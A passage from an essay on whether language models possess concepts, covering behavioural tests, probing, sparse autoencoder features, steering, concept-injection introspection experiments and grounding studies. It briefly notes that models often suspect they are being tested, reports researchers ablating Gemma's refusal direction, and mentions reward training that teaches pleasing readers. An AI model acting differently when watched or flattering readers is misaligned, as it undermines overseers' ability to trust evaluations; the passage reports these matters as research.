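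Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf applied the distinction to language models in 2024. They noted that performance can fall short of competence for reasons such as extra demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference from other processes in the network. They warned against two human-centred biases. One is to assume that a model that fails lacks the ability, when something that would not trouble a person may have hindered it. The other is to assume that a model that succeeds by a method unlike ours has no general method. A reader of the arithmetic study could easily make the second mistake by objecting to the narrow rules themselves rather than to how far they extend.

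The model may also misread the task. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his son needs surgery, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle said instead that the mother had died. They compare this to the way many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah's ark. In both cases, the question's resemblance to a familiar one may have triggered the familiar answer. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which may affect their answers.

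In *Going Whole Hog*, a defence of the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and invent things, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who deny that humans have minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

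This is persuasive about whether something has a mind, but much less so about whether it has a particular concept. A child who keeps calling gifts "debts" clearly has a mind, but she probably lacks the concept of a debt.

Testers also risk explaining away every failure, so each excuse needs its own test. If chunking explains the strawberry mistake, the model should do better when the tester separates the letters with spaces. If the familiar riddle explains the surgeon mistake, the model should get the family relations right in a story that does not resemble the riddle. If the model still fails, the excuse was probably wrong.

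### Starting from behaviour

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that behaviour is still the right place to start, even though it can mislead in many ways. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that we would credit a lifelong pen-pal with a mind without ever having seen him, and that it would be arbitrary to change our judgement only because he turned out to be a machine. They hold that we may attribute beliefs and similar states to a model based on its behaviour, unless we find a specific reason not to.

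They deny that "it's just multiplying matrices" is such a reason. We can describe a person's behaviour in terms of neurons without denying that she has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever similarly object to inferring "it is *just* X" from "it is X". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

Both replies succeed against very general descriptions of how models work. The bred skull network and the trained one both use matrix multiplication, so its presence doesn't show which of them represents the symmetry. Saying that a machine looks up every reply in a table is different, because this rules out the machine inferring anything. An explanation of a system's internal process counts against its having a concept only if it competes with the explanation that the system has the concept.

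Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some explanations do compete. People have written a great deal about their conscious experiences, and a model trained on that writing could produce similar reports without having any experiences. Similarly, a model can learn to recite the definition of a haiku from the many texts that define one. Behaviour is therefore a better starting point when it goes beyond what the training text is likely to supply.

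They also argue that attributing an ability to a model is useful because it lets us predict what else the model will do. A model with theory of mind, for example, should succeed on other tasks that require it, so testers can check the attribution by giving it those tasks. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that Mary did not know about the mould in her crisps, but it predicted her behaviour no better than chance. Without a good explanation of that failure, testers have to narrow the attribution to what the model can reliably do.

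A more radical reply, which Block attributes to Michael Dummett, is that internal processes matter only if they affect what a system does or would do. This view fits most of the examples here. Altered photographs expose the stop-sign detector, longer numbers might expose the arithmetic rules, and a new network exposes the system that can't learn one. Only Block's machine passes every possible test of the relevant kind, and nobody can build it. The skull networks are a borderline case, since no input distinguishes them but further training probably would.

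But knowing that some test would reveal a difference doesn't help a tester much if she has no idea which one. Suppose a model's judgments about debts rest on a shortcut that fails once in 10,000 ordinary questions. If she asks 1,000 such questions, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while a service that answers a million a day will make about 100 mistakes daily. If she could learn by inspecting the network that the shortcut depends on the word "owe", she could test the model with ten stories about debts that never use the word.

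## What evidence from inside the model adds

A tester who suspects that a model recognises debts by the word "owe" can look inside the network as well as write new stories. She can record the activations while the model reads a story, change some of them, and see whether the model's verdict changes. The weakest evidence she can get this way is that the activations contain information about debts. Evidence that the model relies on that information when it answers correctly is much stronger.

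### Decoding

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to continue the lists with legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how the researchers checked whether the model represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a separate and much simpler network, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

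This shows only that the activations carry information about the board. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a person's heart rate represents how excited she is in the same sense. The moves also determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position even if the model had not. Researchers therefore often prefer probes that can only add up weighted activations. If such a probe succeeds, the information is at least in a form that the rest of the network could easily use.

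Decoding also cannot show that a system represents something incorrectly. Baker and colleagues describe a woman wearing glasses that flip her view left to right. At first she reaches left for objects on her right, but her visual system carries as much information about their positions as before, and a probe trained on it could locate them perfectly.

Large models also give a probe more chances to succeed by accident. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the model's size. Once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models' activations disappeared.

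### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A probe finds only the concepts a researcher thought to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used a method that doesn't require a list of concepts in advance to study Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now long out of date.

The method assumes that each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. Such a space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model can have many more features than neurons, and a single neuron may contribute to hundreds of them. To separate the features, the researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations from halfway through the model. It rebuilds each list of activations **x** as a weighted sum of directions **d**ᵢ,

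**x̂** = **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ,

where **b** is a constant and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly feature *i* is active. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖.

The autoencoders' training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction and having many features active at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average piece of text. To label a feature, the researchers read the texts that activated it most.

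A feature's *sensitivity* is how reliably it responds to a thing in its different forms. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. So the feature does not detect only the English name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a later example, a feature for eyes that Tarng and colleagues found in 2025. It responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

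A feature for famous landmarks would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in every language, so the researchers had to check the bridge feature's *specificity*, or how little else activates it. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. The texts that activated it strongly were all about the bridge. Texts about other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments activated it more weakly.

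*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Whether the objection matters depends on what the rest of the network does with weak activations, which ratings of texts cannot show. The ratings also provide little information about sensitivity, because the researchers started from texts on which the feature was active and so could not count the mentions of the bridge that it missed.

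### Changing the feature

The researchers next fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, a technique called steering. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked about it, but now it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, which decoding could not have established.

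But amplifying the feature this strongly might produce text about the bridge even if the model normally identifies the bridge in some other way. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher should remove it, or swap it for another at ordinary strength, and check that the answers change as expected.

Anthropic's researchers did this for other features in 2025, in the same study that traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. When the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", features for Texas were active. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is what we would expect if the model works out the state first and then its capital. If the swap had only made the model more likely to talk about California, it would not necessarily have named the capital.

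Li and colleagues similarly edited an Othello model's activations so that, according to the probe, a square changed colour. The model then mostly chose moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could reach that position.

### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding, who co-wrote the conditional analysis of abilities, proposed three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

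The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Landau and Keren explain the difficulty with an example from Fodor. Suppose a brain state that dogs normally cause also occurs when someone sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents a dog, she has made a mistake, but if it represents "a dog or a horse in poor light", she hasn't. We can't tell from correlation which of these it represents, and the stop-sign detector raised the same problem.

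A common answer is that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of representing. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives a model's states functions because it keeps the states that help. If training kept a feature because responding to the Golden Gate Bridge improved the model's predictions, then its activation in a conversation about something else is an error. This helps but doesn't settle what the function is. The feature's weak response to other bridges may also have improved predictions, in which case its function would be broader than its label.

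Othello-GPT meets the three criteria more clearly than the Golden Gate feature. Its activations carry information about the board, and the model uses that information to choose legal moves. When the researchers edited the activations for a square, they no longer matched the position that the moves had produced, and the model made the errors one would expect from that mismatch. Steering the Golden Gate feature showed that it influences the model, but not that the model needs it to answer questions about the bridge.

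### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish three tiers:

- In *conceptual understanding*, a feature connects the different appearances of one thing, such as the name of a bridge and a picture of it.
- In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model connects features with one another to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps up with changes.
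- In *principled understanding*, a compact mechanism, or circuit, replaces many separately memorised facts.

Othello-GPT's board belongs in the middle tier, since the model has to update it after every move. A well-known example of the top tier comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 examined a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. For a long time the network did well only on the sums in its training data. Later in training it began to get new ones right, a change known as grokking. By then it was treating numbers as angles around a circle and combining them with identities such as

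cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

The same few identities cover all 12,769 possible sums, whereas the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in larger models each covered a limited range.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model has mechanisms from the upper tiers alongside memorised fragments and rules of thumb. The tiers therefore classify how a model does a particular task, not the model as a whole.

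An abilities theorist will object to the lowest tier because a feature that supports no inference is not a concept. Brandom's parrot has a sensitive and specific response to red things, but it infers nothing. Likewise, a feature that only becomes active when the bridge comes up is at most part of an ability to recognise the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz could answer that training creates features only because they help the model predict text, so a feature that affected nothing would never form. But a feature can make a word more likely without being used in an inference. The features for Texas come much closer to being used in one, because the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and it answered Sacramento when researchers substituted features for California.

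An abilities theorist can treat such features as evidence without claiming that they are concepts. Bulov held that having a concept requires something that coordinates the abilities involved, and nobody could test this directly in people. In a model, a researcher could weaken a feature for debts and check whether the model gets worse at sorting debts from gifts, explaining what a debt is and working out who owes what. If all three abilities decline while the model can still do arithmetic and read long stories, they probably depend on something they share. If only its explanations get worse, the model may use one mechanism to define debts and another to recognise them, which is one way a potemkin could arise.

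### Inserting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, that tested whether a model could report a concept that a researcher had inserted into its activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations at the end of a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the result for one word to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

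A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and did so before writing the word for any other reason. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported detecting a thought. The insertions also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

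The model usually did not detect the insertion. In one trial it answered that it detected no thought, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, and then changed its answer. Stronger insertions often made its output incoherent.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Gemma model and five others that process images, showing each a blank grey picture during the insertions.

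| Study and model | Detected an insertion | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

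The studies used different prompts, insertion strengths and scoring, so the rows are not a ranking. But in every study that measured noticing and naming separately, models noticed insertions more often than they could name them. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is odd but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the insertion makes them more likely to say the word.

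Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested that explanation by making the same insertions but asking only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma named the concept 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts and required the exact word. A push towards the word therefore doesn't fully explain Gemma's success. None of the other models showed the same advantage, although one could not follow the instructions for the comparison. Gemma's success rate also fell to 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object, and to zero when the model had to say whether there was a thought before saying what it saw.

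Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what detection shows. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

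This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but for concept possession it matters more that the model can name the concept. Lindsey extracted the pattern for bread from a request to talk about bread. If a model can use that pattern to answer a question about its own state, the pattern has a role beyond the setting it came from. This is some evidence of a reusable representation, though naming bread doesn't involve making inferences about bread.

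A model's failure to report an inserted concept is weak evidence that it lacks the concept, because reporting is a separate skill. Macar and colleagues found that detecting an insertion and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms, and that reliable detection appears only after a stage of training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. Before any such training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials where none had been inserted. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model trained to detect insertions correctly named "volcano", which was not among its training examples.

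### Thinking of one thing while writing about another

In the insertion experiments, the researcher puts the concept into the model. Lindsey also tested whether a model could activate a concept itself without writing about it. He asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. At each word of the copied sentence, he measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the pattern for aquariums, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

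In every Claude model he tested, the similarity was above the baseline for unrelated words when he told the model to think about aquariums, and higher than when he told it *not* to. The word "aquariums" appears in both instructions, so its presence in the prompt cannot explain the difference. Mentioning in the prompt that he often, or didn't often, think about aquariums made much less difference. In Opus 4.1 the similarity fell back to the baseline by the network's last layer, so the model seems to have represented aquariums without being about to write the word.

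Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the same effect in Gemma with 150 concepts. They told the model to write a fixed sentence about a photograph while either imagining something else or trying not to think about it. In the later layers, the similarity was higher for 95–99% of the concepts when the model was told to imagine them than when it was told not to think about them.

This experiment comes close to directly testing what Evans called the ability to think of an object. Most tests infer that ability from what a model writes, but a model can write "aquarium" just because the word often appears in similar text. Here the model writes the same text whatever it is told to think about, so the evidence comes from inside the model.

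But on Evans's account, a thought also ascribes a property to its object. A model told to think that aquariums are expensive might activate patterns for both "aquarium" and "expensive" without combining them, just as active patterns for John, Mary and loving do not show who loves whom. Lindsey also did not test whether the model could use what it represented. In a harder test, researchers would give the model the prices of an aquarium and a birdcage, ask it to work out silently which costs more while it copies an unrelated sentence, and then ask for the answer in one word. If swapping the patterns for "aquarium" and "birdcage" during the copying reversed the answer, the model would have been using a thought about those objects that it had not written down.

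### Limits of feature methods

All of this depends on finding the right features, and what researchers find depends partly on their methods. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, chose how many features each autoencoder would have. Beckmann and Queloz list several known problems, including splitting, where a larger autoencoder divides a single feature into several narrower ones, and absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers. For example, a feature for bridges might stay inactive on the Golden Gate Bridge because that bridge has its own feature. A tester could mistake this for a gap in the model's grasp of bridges.

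The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison, about 30% of the features matched.

Features can also look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights gave features about as interpretable, on an automated rating, as those from trained transformers. Text has structure of its own, and some of it probably survives in the activations of any network that processes it. But an untrained network could not pass the test with Dallas and California, because it has no correct answers to change. The 2025 finding is a good reason to give little weight to a feature's label and examples until someone has shown that the model uses the feature.

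The autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained at the layer they covered. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million pieces of text. Failing to find a feature for debts is therefore weak evidence that a model has no concept of a debt.

### Using the mechanism to choose the next test

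Because inspection and behavioural tests have different weaknesses, a tester can use each to check the other:

1. She tests the model's behaviour and records what it gets right.
2. She finds which activations its correct answers depend on, by removing or swapping them.
3. She works out what a mechanism of that kind would do with inputs nobody has tried, including where it would fail.
4. She gives those inputs to the unaltered model.

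If the features that drive a model's verdicts on debts respond mainly to the word "owe", an evaluator should predict that the model will miss the debt in a story where Ben lends Ana £50 until Friday, and wrongly find one in "Ana owes her success to Ben". If the features respond to the obligation to repay, the model should get both cases right, and its verdict on the loan should change when Ben tells Ana to keep the money.

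A question chosen in this way can provide as much evidence as many ordinary ones. In the earlier example, the probability that a model had the concept stayed at 66% no matter how many questions it passed that shared one shortcut. Suppose the tester uses inspection to find a question that 95% of models with the concept pass, but only 5% of models relying on the shortcut do. Passing it would raise the probability to about 97%.

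Macar and colleagues made such a prediction about insertions. They suspected that training models to refuse requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts, and that this hid an ability to detect insertions. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The behavioural test alone had made the model look much less able than it was, though the higher rate appeared in an altered model, not the one people use.

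The procedure can also justify crediting a model with more than anyone has tested, as with Wu's map and its search procedure. But a network is seldom as simple as that map. If a prediction fails, the tester may have misdescribed the mechanism, or another mechanism may have produced the answer. Another mechanism may also be responsible when she removes a feature and the model still answers correctly, so she should look for one before concluding that the feature did nothing.

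## Whether a model's concept is the same as a person's

A neurologist who has never had a headache and a patient who has one every week can talk to each other about headaches, although most of what each knows about them is different. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used this kind of difference to ask whether a machine could share our concepts. He distinguished a concept's content, which is what it refers to, from a thinker's conception, which is the information she connects with it. A model that passes every test for the concept of a headache might still differ from people in either respect. Its concept might refer to something that merely accompanies headaches, or it might refer to headaches but come with a conception unlike any person's.

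### What a system's job requires it to represent

Butlin relied on the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and added that the parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is supposed to do. A medical triage chatbot, for example, is supposed to work out what is probably wrong with a user and recommend what to do. Whether it succeeds depends on the user's actual condition, so it needs information about her, such as that she has a red patch on her calf and lives in the tropics. Its job therefore concerns skin and rashes, even though it receives only text.

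GPT-3 was trained to continue text in a likely way. How likely a continuation is doesn't depend on the actual condition of anyone's skin, so Butlin concluded that GPT-3 represented the words "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes, and therefore lacked the concepts.

Butlin considered two objections. The first was that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, which might suggest that it knew facts about the world. Butlin replied that it could do this by tracking which sentences are common, since true sentences often are, and that this would also lead it to repeat common misconceptions. The second objection was that people used GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world. Butlin answered that a use gives a thing a function only if that use helped to shape the thing, so using a dictionary as a doorstop does not give it the function of holding doors open.

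The argument infers too quickly from the function of a whole model to the functions of its parts. Othello-GPT was trained only to continue lists of moves, yet it came to represent the board. Representing skin might similarly help a model to continue sentences about skin. Models cannot memorise most of their training text, and Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that guessing a missing word in a physics textbook without having memorised the text takes some grasp of meaning. Butlin could reply that moves determine an Othello position, whereas text does not determine the state of anyone's skin. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 represented only words.

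### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

Even if a chatbot represents something to do with rashes, it may not have *our* concept of a rash. Butlin argues that it could, based on social externalism, the view that what a person's concepts refer to depends partly on other speakers. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 example, he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he used it in a community where some people could tell them apart. Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts with his arthritis patient. In another of Burge's cases, a man who believes that sofas are religious artefacts is still thinking about sofas.

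Philosophers disagree about how this borrowing works, and Butlin argued that a chatbot could take part on any of three accounts:

- On the account closest to Putnam and Burge, non-experts are ready to accept correction from experts. A chatbot might call a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo, and use the word correctly after the user objects.
- Laura and François Schroeter hold that people take their own and others' uses of a word to be obviously about the same thing, and so join a shared tradition of using it. A chatbot could treat a user's word "shingles" in the same way.
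- Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan point out that people detect many things through what others say. Someone who cannot recognise a curlew's call can still know when one is nearby because a friend mentions it. A chatbot could likewise detect headaches through users' reports of them.

Headaches are a harder case than elms because Putnam had at least seen trees, while a chatbot could know everything in the textbooks about headaches without ever having felt pain. Some philosophers hold that certain concepts, such as pain and red, are available only to someone who has had the experience. Butlin replied that Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary expert on colour science who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, would presumably understand the sentence "rashes are typically red". He also mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and became an author, and the athlete Zion Clark,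 who was born without legs and can certainly understand a sentence about kicking a penalty.

These examples support the claim that no particular sense or limb is necessary. They are weaker evidence that a thinker can do without all of them, because Keller could touch and smell, and Clark can see other people kick. Butlin acknowledged that a chatbot's conception might differ from ours more than Keller's or Clark's does, but held that such differences don't generally prevent understanding.

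### What becomes of the argument for current models

After training models to predict text, developers now train them further using people's ratings of the models' answers and tasks with checkable results. Many models also accept images and act through software tools. Butlin defines a system's function as the performance that guided its production *or modification*, so this later training also helps determine a model's function.

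The functions a model acquires from training with rewards depend on what developers reward. If they reward a model for repairing a program so that it runs, success depends on the program. If they reward medical answers that ordinary readers like, the model may only have acquired the function of pleasing readers. If they reward answers that match a confirmed diagnosis, success depends on the patient's condition, as it does for Butlin's chatbot. The case that many current models have concepts is therefore stronger than it was for GPT-3, though it may be stronger for concepts about software than for concepts about skin conditions.

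Søgaard objects that Butlin's view could treat two identical models differently. Suppose a model goes through feedback training but none of its weights change, because it was already doing as well as it could. On Butlin's view, the model would now refer to skin, while a copy made before the training would not. Søgaard considers this absurd, especially since developers copy models all the time. Butlin could reply that history can matter in this way. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because of where it came from. But if Butlin is right, no test of behaviour or activations could distinguish the two models, and a tester would have to consult the training records.

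Søgaard thinks that models can refer to things in two ways, even without feedback training. The first is through a chain of speakers who pass on a name. A man is called James because other people picked up the name, not because he fits a description, and a model can pick up the name in the same way. The second, on which Søgaard puts more weight for colours, is through how a model organises its representations. Programs can match the organisation of words in one language to that in another well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. This is good evidence that the two are organised alike, but it does not connect either of them to the world, so Søgaard calls the kind of reference it supports "weak".

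### Concepts that draw on perception and memory

People often work out whether a chair will fit in a car by imagining the chair rotating, rather than by comparing measurements. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, builds an account of human concepts around such cases. Shea describes a concept as a label that a thinker can hold in working memory and combine freely with others. It also gives her access to what she has stored in systems for seeing, moving, finding her way and judging how things feel. A reader asked to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown can picture the gown flapping, although she has never seen or read about such a thing. She forms the thought by combining the labels, and uses the specialised systems to fill in the scene and draw conclusions from it.

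Shea thinks this link sets human thinking apart, at least for now. Ordinary computer programs can combine symbols freely, and neural networks can learn specialised skills from experience, but people use both abilities together.

In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher applies the account to language models. When she considers whether to plant lavender by her front door, she pictures it there, imagines the hum of bees and recalls that lavender grows well in south-facing spots. ChatGPT answers the same question with a helpful list of pros and cons. Fisher argues that it cannot simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender because it cannot do these things, so it fails what she takes to be a test for genuine concepts. She adds that language models seem to generate text that happens to express facts about lavender, rather than recalling those facts.

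The second claim is doubtful, because the experiment that swapped features for Texas and California showed a model using stored information about both states. The first claim needs updating for models that take images as input. But accepting a photograph of a chair is different from imagining a chair, and a model that answers correctly about the chair and the car may have worked out the answer from their typical dimensions. To show that the model simulated the scene, a researcher would need evidence that its answer depended on the parts of the network that process images.

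In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to Fisher and agrees that current AI systems don't simulate as people do, but does not conclude that they lack concepts. Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can have more or less demanding definitions. A less demanding definition might require only the ability to combine representations freely, and would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A more demanding one could add simulation, working memory, control of attention and monitoring of one's own thinking. Shea recommends saying which of these capacities one means and what they explain.

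Part of the dispute is still factual, because the choice of definition does not affect whether a model can use something like a picture to answer a question asked in words. Shea also raises the borderline case of a model that learns from text alone which colours resemble which. Such a model may have a representation of colours in which it could run simulations, even though it has never processed an image.

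### Which parts of human concepts models reproduce

If models learn mostly from language, their conceptions should be most like ours where language carries the most information. Xu, Peng and colleagues (not the group that ran the reverse dictionary test) tested this with about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). People had already rated how strongly they experience the thing each word names through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. They had also rated seven other properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each thing is.

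The researchers asked four models for the same ratings and compared the models' ratings with those of individual people. The table gives the number of properties for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Model | Other properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
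| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons for the other properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. The true decline may be steeper, because the researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare for the senses and actions, which made a shortfall harder to detect. Every match on a sense or an action came from GPT-4, by far the best of the models. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm.

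At first, the models answered some of these questions by saying they had no body. Xu and colleagues therefore asked how much *human beings* experience each thing, for example through touch. A model can answer that from knowledge about people, just as Mary could rate how red things look to others. High ratings don't show that a model has anything like a sense of touch. Low agreement with people's ratings shows a gap in what the model knows or reports about human experience.

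GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM from text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the properties most closely tied to vision in people's ratings, and this tie accounted for 70% of the variation in how much it improved. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides learning from images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model can reach that level without training on images.

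*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) made a fairer comparison, between text-only models and otherwise similar models trained on images. Both were given only text. The more visual a sentence was, the better the models trained on images matched readers' brain activity relative to the text-only models. This is better evidence that learning from images changes how a model represents text, though a person's brain activity while reading about a flower is only an indirect measure of her concept of a flower.

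For abstract concepts, models' knowledge of human experience is closer to people's than the models' unprompted associations are. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They measured whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same nouns.

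The correlation between models and people was at most 0.38, while the researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. The people were German speakers and the models saw English translations, which might have lowered the correlation. But a second experiment, based on a different study, gave a similar result, 0.37 compared with 0.92 for people. Using larger models or models trained on images did not close the gap.

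The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to rate nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. For the 93 words used in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human figure when rating and 31.8% when listing. Models also often failed to use something they knew in the supermarket stories, but the listing task has no wrong answers. Someone who responds to "justice" with "court" instead of "anger" hasn't made a mistake about justice. The results are good evidence that these models have a different conception of justice from most people's, but not that they are thinking about something other than justice.

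### Contents that people lack

Cappelen and Dever suggest that some of a model's contents may lie outside human concepts. They imagine that people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical, weather, traffic and many other records and identifies a crucial factor. It finds the factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent period of high pressure. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, or it could fit none of our categories. Even if the system labelled it with an English phrase such as "high risk", it might not mean what we mean by that phrase.

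As possible evidence that a model's concepts differ from a person's, Cappelen and Dever cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 described what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. One neuron seemed to respond to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but it also responded to "police". The best description of another was "truth, skin or sun". For most neurons, GPT-4's descriptions captured little of what the neuron did. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that this proves anything. A simpler explanation is that one neuron often contributes to many features, so a neuron that responds to an odd mixture of things need not represent a single odd concept.

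Cappelen and Dever also consider how people could understand a machine's content that differs from human ones. People could find a human content that plays a similar role. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so the two differ in meaning, but a listener who treated one as the other would usually understand well enough. People could also adopt the machine's category and give it a name, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" only means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", we have gained little more than a label. For us to gain the concept, the word would have to refer to the property itself, as Putnam's "elm" refers to elms. People would then be non-experts borrowing a concept from a machine. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether this would work, because deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more, and a machine may not know anything in our sense.

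### Reading a failed test

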